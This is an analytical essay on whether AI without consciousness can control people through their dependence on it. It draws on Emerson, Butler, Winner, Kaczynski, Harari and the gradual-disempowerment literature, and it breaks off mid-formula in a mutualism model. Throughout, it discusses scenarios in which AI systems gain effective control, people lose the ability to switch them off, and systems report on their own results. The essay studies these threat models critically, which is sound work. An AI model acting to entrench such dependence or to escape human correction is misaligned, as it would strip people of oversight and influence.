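# Can AI without consciousness control people through their dependence on machines?

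## What dependence, influence and control mean here

People rely on computers, phones, the internet and, increasingly, AI systems for work, money, information and company. Writers on technology disagree about whether this reliance amounts to control, meaning that systems with no mind can govern what people do because people cannot manage without them. People who depend on a system still make their own choices, but their need for it affects which choices are practical. This differs from the better-known worry about an AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes power by its own actions and against people's wishes.

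Much of the disagreement comes from using the same words in different senses. "Control" can mean anything from nudging someone to imprisoning them, and "dependence" covers both a diabetic's need for insulin and a commuter's fondness for a particular café. An ordinary case helps to separate these meanings.

### A courier and her app

For example, a courier delivers restaurant meals by bicycle. An app on her phone assigns her jobs and sets her route for each. It also rates her on customers' scores, her punctuality and how many offered jobs she accepts, and this rating determines which jobs she sees the next week. She has no human supervisor, and she has never met anyone who works for the company that owns the app.

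*Influence* is any effect on what a person thinks or does. The app influences her when it shades a busy district red on the map and she cycles there. By this definition, almost everything influences her, including the rain, so it means little to show that a system influences people.

*Dependence* is needing something for one's aims while having few other ways to achieve them. The courier pays her rent with what she earns through the app, and if she can find no other work, she depends on it heavily. Dependence describes her position, whatever the app is doing, so she depends on it as much on her day off as when she is working.

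*Control* is influence that reliably brings a person's behaviour towards a particular outcome and corrects for deviations. Rain reliably slows her down, but it doesn't control her, because it doesn't get heavier to compensate when she buys a better jacket. If she starts to turn down long trips to the suburbs, however, her rating drops and she gets fewer offers, and they recover only when she accepts the long trips again. If this happens reliably, the arrangement meets the definition, even though nobody has given her an order or threatened her and she is free to delete the app. *Indirect control* is control of this kind, which works through a person's need for a system, without commands or force.

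A stricter definition of control would settle the dispute in advance. In *The Bases of Social Power*, the social psychologists French and Raven (1959) said that one party exerts "positive control" over another when it produces the change it intended, and "negative control" when the other party moves the opposite way. The word "intended" limits control to those who have intentions. The definition above requires only an outcome and a process of correction. It leaves open whether a mind must produce them, which philosophers disagree about.

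### Three words about minds

People often use "conscious" to mean several different things. *Consciousness* here means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but found none of them pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient. *Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that adjusts to reach an outcome, whether or not the system feels or understands anything.

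The courier has all three. Her hands hurt in January, a good tip cheers her up, and when a bridge is closed she looks for another way across. The app has at least the third. If she gets stuck at a level crossing, it can pass her next job to a closer rider so that the food still arrives hot. It can do this without feeling anything about the food or the courier.

At least on the looser definition of control, a system can therefore steer people without being conscious. Software that only compares delivery times with a target, and adjusts the offers until the two match, might control much of what the courier does. Consciousness is also not enough for control, since a conscious being with no means of affecting the courier would control nothing she does.

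### Emerson's account of power and dependence

The standard account in sociology of how needing something puts a person in its power comes from Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson argued that power belongs to the relation between two actors, each of which may be a person or a group, and he objected to treating it as a possession. The statement that someone "is powerful" has no content until one adds "over whom", because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another.

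Emerson started from dependence. Actor B depends more on actor A the greater B's stake, or "motivational investment", in goals that A can help or hinder, and less the more B can achieve those goals elsewhere. The burden of going elsewhere also matters. In a footnote, Emerson mentions an employee with other job openings, who depends less on the current employer if taking one of them would involve little travel or other burden. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left exactly how stake and alternatives combine as a question for experiment.

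He then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set the two quantities equal:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

In words, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Because dependence usually runs both ways, a second equation holds alongside the first:

$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

The difference between the two powers, $P_{AB} - P_{BA}$, is A's *power advantage*.

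In the courier's case, A is the company that owns the app and B is the courier. If the app is the only one operating in her town, she has no alternative, and her stake is high because she pays her rent with what she earns through it. The company also needs her to deliver meals, but hundreds of other riders could take her place. If two rival apps then open, her stake stays the same because her rent has not changed, but her alternatives improve. Her dependence on the original company therefore falls, and so does the company's power over her.

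How far it falls depends on how much she loses by switching. If her rating doesn't transfer, she starts on each rival app without one and gets the worst jobs for a month or two. Even with three apps to choose from, she is then in a weaker position than she would be if her rating moved with her. The figures below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented only to show the direction of each change.

| Situation | Courier's dependence on the company | Company's dependence on the courier | Company's power advantage |
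| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One app, many couriers | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Three apps, rating does not transfer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three apps, rating transfers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One app, few couriers on a stormy night | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| One app, all couriers refuse jobs together | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last two rows show the company depending on its couriers. On a stormy night, orders pile up and few riders are willing to go out, so each rider matters more and the company may have to offer extra pay. When all the couriers act together, the company cannot replace them. Emerson treated coalition as one of four ways an unequal relation can move back towards balance, and he read Marx's call to the workers of the world as an appeal to form one. The weaker side can also come to want less of what the stronger side provides, as when a courier moves in with her sister and needs less rent money, or it can find other sources.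 Finally, the stronger side can come to want more from the relation, as the company might if it began to advertise its contented riders.

Each side still has power over the other when the relation is balanced. In the last row, neither side has an advantage, but each could hurt the other badly and has to take account of that in nearly everything it does. Emerson remarked that in such cases it might even make sense to speak of both parties "being controlled by the relation itself", though he did not develop the thought. For the courier, this suggests a kind of control with no controller, in which the arrangement binds everyone, including the company.

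People can also adjust to an unequal relationship without making it more equal. In what Emerson called *cost reduction*, the weaker party's values change so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. A courier who hated late shifts may, after a year of working them, come to think of herself as a night person. She suffers less, but the company has as much power over her as before because she still has nowhere else to work. How often couriers complain is therefore a poor measure of the company's power.

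Emerson offered modest evidence. He cited two experiments on small groups, in which people conformed more when they had a larger stake in the group and less when other groups would accept them. These findings fit both halves of his definition of dependence, but they concern relations between people, so applying them to software requires a further inference.

### Where the formula stops

Power in Emerson's sense is a potential. French and Raven likewise described power as potential influence, and influence as "kinetic power". A company might have great power over the courier and never use it. She would then depend on the company, but by the definition above it would not control her. (Political philosophers call it domination when someone lives under another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used.) Emerson held that power becomes visible only when the stronger party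 makes a demand that the weaker party would rather refuse. Dependence becomes control only when something steers the dependent person and something detects when the steering has failed.

The power can also extend beyond the dealings that created it. Emerson gave the example of someone who could draw another person into crime because that person depends on them for love and respect. Similarly, a courier who needs the jobs might agree to let the app track her location on her days off, which has nothing to do with delivering meals.

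It is also unclear whether an app can be an actor in Emerson's sense. He meant persons and groups, which includes the company but not clearly its software. One passage in his paper gives some support for a broader reading. He imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves in and befriends one of them. He predicts that the child with two friends will slowly come to dominate the child with one, even if none of the three understands what is happening. Power can therefore grow out of the pattern of alternatives without anyone planning it. But the children still want things from each other and ask for them, so the example does not show that power can arise without minds.

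In the three-app case, competition makes the courier less dependent on each company, but not necessarily on delivery apps in general. If every restaurant in town takes its orders through an app, she can choose which company's software assigns her work, but she can't avoid such software altogether. Whether she has alternatives therefore depends on whether we mean alternatives to a particular firm or to a whole way of organising the work. People who disagree about who controls her are often counting different alternatives.

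### How many people rely on these systems

The courier's situation matters because it is not rare. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 84 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone (ITU, 2026). In 2005, only a little over 1 billion people, about 15 per cent of the population, were online. The share passed half in 2019, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026).

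Internet use varies widely around the average. ITU puts it at 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones, and about 2 billion people remain offline.

AI assistants have spread faster still. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "collective 1.2B weekly users" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The figure refers to its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to Engadget's live report, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman repeated that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If each user is one person, this self-reported figure is nearly a fifth of everyone online. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's earlier disclosures, including 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 1 billion at the end of August 2026. It also cites a Bloomberg report from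 December 2026 that more than 100 million of the current users pay, counting individual subscribers and business seats.

Among rivals, Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month, and Meta said in autumn 2025 that more than a billion people a month used its assistant, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026). TVN24 also warns that monthly and weekly totals cannot be compared directly, because someone who opens an app once in a month counts in the monthly total but may not count in the weekly one.

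These figures all measure use, and people can use a chatbot without depending on it. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday counts as a weekly user, but could have opened a cookbook. To measure dependence in Emerson's sense, we would also need to know what each person stands to lose and what else they could turn to, which can't be learned from a count of users. Roughly one ChatGPT user in twelve pays for it, which may mean that they have something to lose. Because there are several big assistants, leaving any one of them may be fairly easy, but, as with the three delivery apps, that doesn't show how easily people could do without assistants altogether.

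### Four answers about the courier

Writers who accept all these facts still give different answers about who or what controls the courier.

On one view, the machines control the courier even though they have no mind, because she and everyone around her need the system so much that its requirements govern her day. A second view concerns the company's dependence on her. It holds that as software and robots replace couriers, and firms and governments no longer need what such workers provide, she loses her say over her own life without anyone having to take control of her. On a third view, the company controls her and the app is only its instrument. On a fourth, her reliance on the app is not control, because she uses it for her own ends, as she uses her bicycle and the road.

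## The view that machines rule because people need them

The idea that machines rule people because people need them is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler proposed it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he published as "Cellarius" in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and predicted that they would replace humans as the dominant creatures on earth.

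He reworked the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that has destroyed most of its machines. About five hundred years earlier, a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had convinced many people there that machines would enslave them, and the civil war that followed reportedly halved the population. The narrator gets a copy from a scholar and translates as much as he can understand.

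*Erewhon* is a satire in which people punish illness as a crime and universities employ Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion. The argument about machines comes from an imaginary writer, reported by a narrator who often loses track of it, so it is poor evidence of Butler's settled opinion. Whether the reasoning is sound doesn't depend on whether he meant it.

### Butler's argument in seven steps

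Without the jokes, the argument of the letter and the treatise goes roughly like this:

1. People cannot survive without machines. The treatise's writer counts any device as a machine, down to knives and clothes. If all of them vanished at once, along with machine-made food and the knowledge of how to make more machines, he reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks.
2. People compete with one another, and better machines help them to win. Anyone who neglects machines, uses inferior ones or fails to replace old ones falls behind, suffers for it and may die.
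3. Each person therefore has a strong reason to build, improve and look after machines, whatever he or she thinks of machines in general.
4. A machine works only if people meet its conditions. A steam engine without coal or repairs stops, or blows up. Machines, the writer says, "will only serve on condition of being served".
5. More and more people therefore spend their lives meeting those conditions, among them stokers, miners, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships.
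6. Machines improve much faster than people do, because people put so much work into improving them.
7. People therefore become steadily more subservient to machines, until the machines hold the real supremacy.

The first five steps concern Butler's own time, and a reader in 1872 could have checked most of them by visiting a mill town. The sixth combines an observation with a guess that the trend will last, and the seventh is a forecast. The treatise's writer says he fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine. In the letter, Butler called the outcome "simply a question of time".

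The argument depends mostly on competition. The first step establishes only dependence, and people depend on air without anyone concluding that air rules them. The second step adds something close to control, because competition pushes people towards more and better machinery and penalises those who don't adopt it. If a mill owner keeps his old looms while his neighbours buy new ones, he loses customers until he buys new looms too or closes. No person or machine has to plan this.

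But the neighbours do the correcting, together with customers who prefer cheaper cloth. So Butler is using a metaphor when he writes that machines rule. People who compete by using machines force one another to serve the machines. The mill owner has to buy the looms either way, but an agreement among mill owners could change his situation.

Butler thought that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better tame than in their present wild state. He did not expect the machines to be cruel. He also insisted that the dependence ran both ways, since machines need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and would fare at least as badly as people if the two were separated.

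A steam engine depends on people to shovel its coal, which on Emerson's account of power ought to give them some power over it. But Emerson measured dependence partly by what a party wants, and the engine wants nothing. If people stop shovelling, a mill owner can make concessions but the engine can't, so they must either meet its conditions or do without it.

### The servant who becomes the master

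Butler's treatise includes the obvious objection that machines exist only to serve human wants, and that people scrap any machine that stops doing so. On this view, the steam engine is "only a more economical kind of horse", and machines must always remain people's inferiors because they owe their existence to being useful.

The writer answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He accepts that machines exist because they are useful, but argues that their usefulness is how they gain power. In the letter, Butler wrote that usefulness to people plays the same part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. People copy and improve a useful machine, then arrange their work and homes around it, and eventually they would suffer badly without it. The servant never visibly becomes the master, so no one would think to resist. The writer also says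 that machines "serve that they may rule", which is another metaphor because it credits them with a purpose.

This is a good reply to one part of the objection. Something that exists because it serves people can still end up constraining them, as many family businesses have. But the reply doesn't show that machines are in charge, and one of Butler's own examples suggests they aren't. He expected watches to drive clocks to extinction, but this would happen because people preferred watches, so people's preferences would still determine which machines survive. People often give up particular machines, usually for better ones, but they can't easily give up machinery as a whole. The courier with three delivery apps was in the same position.

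Butler ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone called this impossible, that would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". That inference is too quick, because a town that cannot do without its river isn't the river's servant. The argument in the treatise is more careful. Its writer admits that destroying all machinery would be fatal, and proposes that people soon destroy whatever they can spare, because waiting will increase the suffering. In the novel people take his advice, so even there they can reverse the rule of the machines, though doing so involves a civil war.

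Butler leaves open whether machines could become conscious. The treatise's writer points to a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and asks what use consciousness is if the plant can manage this without it. He then offers a choice. Either much behaviour that people call mechanical already contains some consciousness, in which case the higher machines may have the germs of it, or else conscious humans descended from things with none, in which case conscious machines might descend from unconscious ones. He doesn't choose between these, and the seven steps don't require him to, since a steam engine needs coal whether or not it feels hungry. (A rival Erewhonian writer calls machines extra limbs of the human body.)

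### Winner's chain of supporting systems

A century later, the American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to state the same worry without treating machines as alive, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He counted *Erewhon* among the works of "technological animism", in which artists portray devices as living things. He took the real subject of these works to be human activity that people have handed over to devices and no longer direct. He stressed that his own argument involved no "occult force".

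Winner began with what a technology needs to work. A car is useless without roads, fuel, repair shops and factories, and each of these has needs of its own. Winner called this the technological imperative and wrote that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." These conditions include other devices and organisations that a technology has to work with, and supplies such as energy, materials, labour and information. A new technique can even create a shortage. Winner remarked that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons learned to transplant them.

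Winner took his main historical example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery raised the demand for coal and steam engines. Building the engines and machines required iron, and making iron required more coal. Transporting these goods required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal. A society that wanted textile machinery had to supply what Winner called "the entire set of means to the means", usually without having known how much that would involve.

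Once people get their food, heat and wages through such a chain, keeping it going becomes a moral matter as well as a practical one, and anyone who proposes to do without electricity seems mad or malicious. People also want to keep it going because they fear a breakdown, in which one important part fails and the rest of the network stops with it. Winner called this "apraxia", after the medical term for an inability to coordinate one's movements, and cited the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast and the 1973 energy crisis as examples.

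He compared having a technology to having a child, which also commits people to a long series of things they did not individually choose. The comparison makes the imperative easier to believe but also less specific to machines, since marriages and mortgages create similar commitments and people don't usually describe those as a form of rule.

The courier's chain includes a phone, a data contract, a bank account, satellite positioning and restaurants willing to take orders on a tablet. Nobody ordered her to get the phone, contract and account, but she can't work without them. The dependence is also unequal. Winner complained that people use "interdependence" for relations in which one side could drop out and the other would barely notice. An electricity company, for example, can do without any one of the households that depend on it. Emerson would have called this difference a power advantage.

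### Reverse adaptation

The technological imperative explains why people keep supplying what their systems require. Winner's second idea is that their aims change as they do so. He called this *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People are usually thought to pick a tool that suits their aim and judge the result by that aim, but in reverse adaptation the aim shifts to fit a tool they already have.

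For instance, a general wish to travel becomes a wish for a car, and a wish to talk to people becomes a need for telephone service. Winner also discussed how American education was changing to suit the multiple-choice tests that testers had devised to measure it and that colleges used for admissions. The tests could measure only what a student could mark in pencil on a sheet, so pupils spent much of their final school year practising for them, and schools had less reason to teach writing, which the tests did not cover.

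This goes further than Emerson's cost reduction, in which the courier only got used to late shifts, because here her aim changes. She might have started the work to pay for a degree, and two years later consider a week good if her acceptance rate stayed above 95 per cent.

Winner thought whole organisations behaved like this too, and he described five patterns. Large technical systems come to control their markets, and to influence the politicians and regulators who are supposed to control them. When they have finished the job society gave them, they look for another. They stimulate the wants that they then satisfy. They also discover threats or shortages that only their own expansion can fix. His examples included NASA, which needed new projects after the Moon landings to keep its organisation together, and power companies that advertised luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity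 while warning of an energy crisis.

Winner used "system" to mean a large combination of equipment and people, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". Phrases such as "the system seeks a mission" are therefore shorthand for what these people do, although they sound like descriptions of Butler's living machines. NASA's managers, engineers and contractors wanted their work to continue, and they argued for projects that would continue it. A sceptic can reasonably ask whether technology explains anything here that these people's interests don't. Winner would answer that people with quite different motives, put in charge of an organisation with the same equipment and running costs, would end up arguing for much the same projects.

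He claimed that the relation between driver and car is often not the one people assume, but not that the car drives itself. Nor did he claim that the five patterns were universal. His hypothesis was that they would matter more as large systems came to dominate more of life. He suggested testing this by working out how much of the American federal budget, or of yearly consumer spending, follows the ordinary order of ends and means and how much follows the reverse, but said that carrying out the test was not his purpose. The book offers a plausible mechanism and some well-chosen cases, mostly American, but does not show how common such cases are.

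### From "Who governs?" to "What governs?"

These two ideas led Winner to ask "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?" Students of politics usually ask the second question, and look for the people or groups with the most influence. Winner agreed that this matters, but thought they should also ask which conditions and requirements determine how a technological society operates, whoever holds office. In the extreme case, people still hold all the senior positions, but the system's requirements determine their decisions so closely that it makes little difference who they are.

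"Governs" is partly a metaphor here, because a requirement can't give orders. But it also has a literal meaning, which can be tested by imagining a change of rulers. Suppose the couriers buy the delivery company and run it as a cooperative. Meals still go cold, so somebody or something still has to match riders to orders minute by minute, and it will help to know which riders turn up on time. If the cooperative can't run the service without the old rating, then the requirements of the service were governing the courier all along. If it abolishes the rating and the food still arrives hot, the former owners had chosen to govern her that way. Most real cases probably fall between the two, with some features of a system necessary and others merely convenient for its owner.

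### The argument from drift

Butler and Winner wrote mainly about machines that people operate. Theodore Kaczynski later applied the argument to machines that make decisions, in his manifesto *Industrial Society and Its Future*. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 others with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The *Washington Post* printed the manifesto in September 1995, after he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper published it.

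Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought one passage of the manifesto to many more readers in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski as the passage's author only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the passage deserved an answer. That seems right, because the crimes don't affect whether the argument is sound.

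Kaczynski suggested that people could easily come to depend on machines so heavily that they would have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decide. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Meanwhile, society would grow more complex, until people could no longer make the decisions that keep it running and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People would not hand over power deliberately, nor would the machines take it because they wanted it. Kaczynski did not show that this would happen, and he treated separately the case in which a small elite keeps the machines under its control.

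The argument is attractive because each step is sensible on its own. It doesn't require anyone to be wicked or especially foolish, or the machines to be conscious or want anything. It also improves on Butler in one respect, because a system that allocates hospital beds or electricity produces decisions that people carry out, whereas a steam engine makes demands on people only in the sense that it stops without coal. If people had to carry out every decision, the system would control them in something close to the literal sense.

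The argument's weak point is its assumption that people who can't make a decision can't judge it either. Most patients couldn't perform heart surgery, but they can find out how many of a surgeon's patients survive, and choose another surgeon. People who could no longer run an electricity grid by hand would still notice blackouts and high bills, and could replace the software responsible. Delegating decisions becomes surrender only if people also lose the ability to tell whether the results are good, or have no alternative to turn to. Kaczynski's conclusion requires this further loss, but he didn't argue for it. People could lose the ability to judge results where those results take decades to appear, or where the systems that make the decisions also report on how well they went.

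He also wrote of "the machines" as though people could only switch them all off at once. In practice, people can retire one system while others keep running, as they do with power stations. This lets them correct particular automated decisions, even though they remain subject to automated decisions in general. Controlling the machines would consist largely of making such corrections.

People could also lose control by overestimating how much they would lose by leaving the machines they depend on, a possibility Kaczynski left out. Winner discussed an example from fiction, E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a civilisation lives underground and relies on one vast Machine for everything. A young man called Kuno crawls up to the surface and finds that he can breathe there without it. Everyone else had assumed the Machine was indispensable and had never checked. The story illustrates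 the possibility but isn't evidence about real systems.

Kaczynski's remedy was to bring down the industrial system before people became more dependent on it. This resembles the advice in "The Book of the Machines" and has the same flaw on a larger scale. If billions of people already rely on the industrial system for food and medicine, destroying it would cause the catastrophe that makes dependence frightening. Someone persuaded by the drift argument would do better to keep skilled people and working alternatives in place while machines take over more decisions.

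### Harari on power without consciousness

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related claim about systems that produce language. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) argued that AI can threaten human civilisation without being conscious or able to move about the physical world. Science fiction, he said, usually assumes that AI needs both abilities before it can endanger people. He saw no evidence that the AI tools of April 2023 had any consciousness, and he thought they were far from mastering movement.

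Harari reasoned that people run their institutions through language. Laws are texts, most money is a record in a computer that people have agreed to trust, and religions and nations rest on stories. A system that handles language better than the average person can therefore take part in all of these without a body. Harari said that AI had "hacked the operating system of human civilization", but the changes he described as having already happened were more limited. AI could write, draw, imitate voices and find loopholes in contracts, and he believed the simpler software behind social media had already polarised societies by choosing what people saw. Most of his other claims were about the future. AI might write the scriptures of new religions, or befriend voters to change their minds, and people might come to rely on a single AI adviser for everything they know. He also thought the whole advertising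 industry might collapse "within a very short time", which it has not done.

Harari's best evidence that AI does not need feelings was a case from 2022, when Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought the claim was almost certainly false, and was more interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk a very well-paid job to protect a chatbot. He argued that AI can create a sense of intimacy without feeling anything, because "it only needs to be able to inspire feelings in us". The case supports that, although it concerns one unusual man. It shows influence rather than control, because there is no sign that LaMDA was steering Lemoine towards losing his job, or would have tried something else if he had kept quiet.

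The following year, Harari explained more concretely to Gardels (2024), in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, how such systems might hold power. A leading corporate tax lawyer would be weaker than any lion in the savannah, but inside the American legal system the same lawyer is "more powerful than all the lions in the world put together", because the lawyer knows how to use that system. Similarly, AI systems don't have to build factories or armies of robots to gain power, because people are installing them in banks, hospitals, schools and armed forces that already have power over others. Harari called them AI bureaucrats and expected them to be "calling the shots".

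He described the AI of 2024 as brilliant in one narrow field and useless outside it, which no longer fits assistants that can turn from tax law to recipes in the same conversation. This doesn't undermine his argument, because the lawyer's power comes from a position in the system, not from being narrow. But lawyers are conscious, so the comparison shows only that power doesn't require physical strength. The courier's rating software is a better example, since it does part of a supervisor's job whether or not it experiences anything.

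Gardels added his own comparison with Hannah Arendt's account of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, who helped to organise mass murder without, in her view, really thinking about what he was doing. The comparison is imperfect. Arendt meant that Eichmann did not reflect, but she did not doubt that he was conscious, so he is not an example of power without experience.

"Bureaucrat" is still a metaphor, though much less stretched than Butler's slaves and masters. A human official has power because an institution has agreed to act on that official's decisions, and the institution can withdraw its agreement. The same is true of software. Harari accepted that people could shut down a single system that went wrong. But he doubted they could undo the whole arrangement if it turned out to be a mistake after a few years with billions of AI bureaucrats at work in every hospital, school and army. He asked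 how anyone would have pulled the plug on the Industrial Revolution. Whether he proves right depends partly on staffing. A hospital can drop its scheduling software next week if it still employs people who know how to draw up a rota, but if it let them go years ago, it has to keep the software running while it trains new ones.

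## The view that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them

Butler's steam engines and people depended equally on each other. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors asked what would happen if machines, and the institutions that use them, no longer needed people. They argued that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because none could run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies both, people lose influence they may never have noticed they had, and this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power.

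In Emerson's terms, the couriers have power over the delivery company when they refuse jobs together, because it depends on them to deliver the meals. Suppose the company then buys a fleet of delivery robots. The courier needs the work as much as before to pay her rent, but a strike would cost the company almost nothing. She has lost a power she held jointly with the other couriers and perhaps never used. Butler's forecast of servitude didn't involve this loss, because his machines still needed people to stoke them.

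### The argument in six claims

AI researchers call a system *aligned* when it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions as well. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems currently serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems run on their labour and thought.
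3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

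The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A mill owner who cares only about profit still has to pay workers enough to keep them coming back. Every economy so far has needed workers, so it is hard to tell how much of people's welfare comes from being needed and how much from votes, laws or kindness.

But being needed does not by itself protect people. Slave-owning societies relied heavily on human labour and treated the labourers atrociously. Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold their work. The argument therefore applies best where people can already strike, resign or vote, because people elsewhere have less influence to lose.

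### The economy, culture and the state

Most people earn their income by working, and their spending gives firms a reason to make what they want. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, firms that replace their staff gain an advantage over firms that don't, and income shifts to whoever owns the systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites economic models in which AI can do every task and wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. People would also lose their jobs as managers, buyers and investors, and would no longer decide what to produce.

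Culture changes as people copy ideas and customs from one another. A custom that left its followers unable to work or feed their children tended to die out with them, so cultures have mostly stayed within limits that keep people alive and productive. If AI systems write the songs, sermons and news reports and also do the work, an idea could spread widely even if its human followers did badly. The paper's most thorough critic accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. However, the old limits were loose enough that duelling lasted for centuries even though it killed healthy young men.

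The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a ruler who relies on soldiers has to consider whether they will fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and taxes on AI profits would remove these reasons to take account of citizens. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, while formally remaining in charge.

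The best evidence about the state comes from oil-rich countries. Mohseni cites a 2001 finding by the political scientist Michael Ross that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. This fits the argument, but it is only a tendency. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need teachers, police officers and engineers, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

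People normally use each of these systems to correct the others. When factories maimed their workers, newspapers reported it, unions paid for campaigns, and voters elected politicians who passed safety laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these remedies at once. Workers without wages can't fund a campaign, while firms that have grown rich from AI can pay for lobbying. If the state also uses AI to shape what people read and believe, they will find it harder to organise against the firms or the state.

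The same connections could also work in people's favour. Voters who still have influence could tax AI profits and share out the money, which would let people keep paying for newspapers and campaigns. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down. The connections between systems don't show that the damaging feedback would win, so Kulveit and colleagues need a separate reason to think it would.

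### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The outcome could be mild or terrible. In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of resources and influence shrinks, although they may live better than before. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole economy serves people at first, then grows tenfold while the share that serves them falls to a fifth. People then have twice as much as before but much less influence. If the share falls to a twentieth instead, they have half as much as before.

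Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme version to "cattle in an industrial farm". The comparison is inexact, because farmers keep cattle alive for their meat and milk, and in this scenario nobody needs anything from people. Working horses, an example Mohseni uses, are a closer parallel. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. But unlike horses, people can vote, own land and object at the start of the process.

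Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of getting it back. By this standard, a government that lets software draft its budgets has not lost control as long as it can change the software's aims or take the job back. People could meet both conditions even if they became rich and kept every formal right.

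### Dependence that feeds itself

A government might find it hard to take the job back if everything around it had sped up in the meantime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about AI and national security, describe how this might happen. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.)

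In their account, a company first uses AI for emails and office administration. This makes the company faster and cheaper, so its competitors have to use AI too. Later, AI runs complex projects, whole departments and supply chains that no person could manage. By then "still more AI is required simply to keep pace". Butler's mill owners also had to match their neighbours' machines, but they could inspect the cloth. A purchasing manager who approves forty orders a day can read every one. When software places forty thousand, she needs a second program to flag the unusual ones, so even supervising the software increases her dependence on AI.

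As in Kaczynski's argument, nobody decides to give up authority, but people become too dependent on the systems to switch them off and lack the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues add that governments would keep AI in their armed forces because an army without it would lose to one with it.

This adds to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People need AI systems more while firms and states need people less, and in Emerson's terms both changes increase the power advantage over people.

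Hendrycks and colleagues spend less than a page on this process and offer no measurements. Their conclusion that AI systems would have "effective control" also has the same weakness as Kaczynski's, because the purchasing manager can still see whether the warehouse has run out of flour. People can also limit the pace. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and because everyone has to stop at once, no trader loses by stopping. The argument is stronger for weapons than for groceries, because no comparable body can impose a halt on rival armies.

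### A model of people and AI as partners

Many people hope that AI and humanity will go on needing each other and that both will gain, as partners do in what biologists call a *mutualism*. Mohseni examines this hope with a mathematical model in which the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources. People get a share $x$ and the AI gets $1 - x$. People's well-being is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

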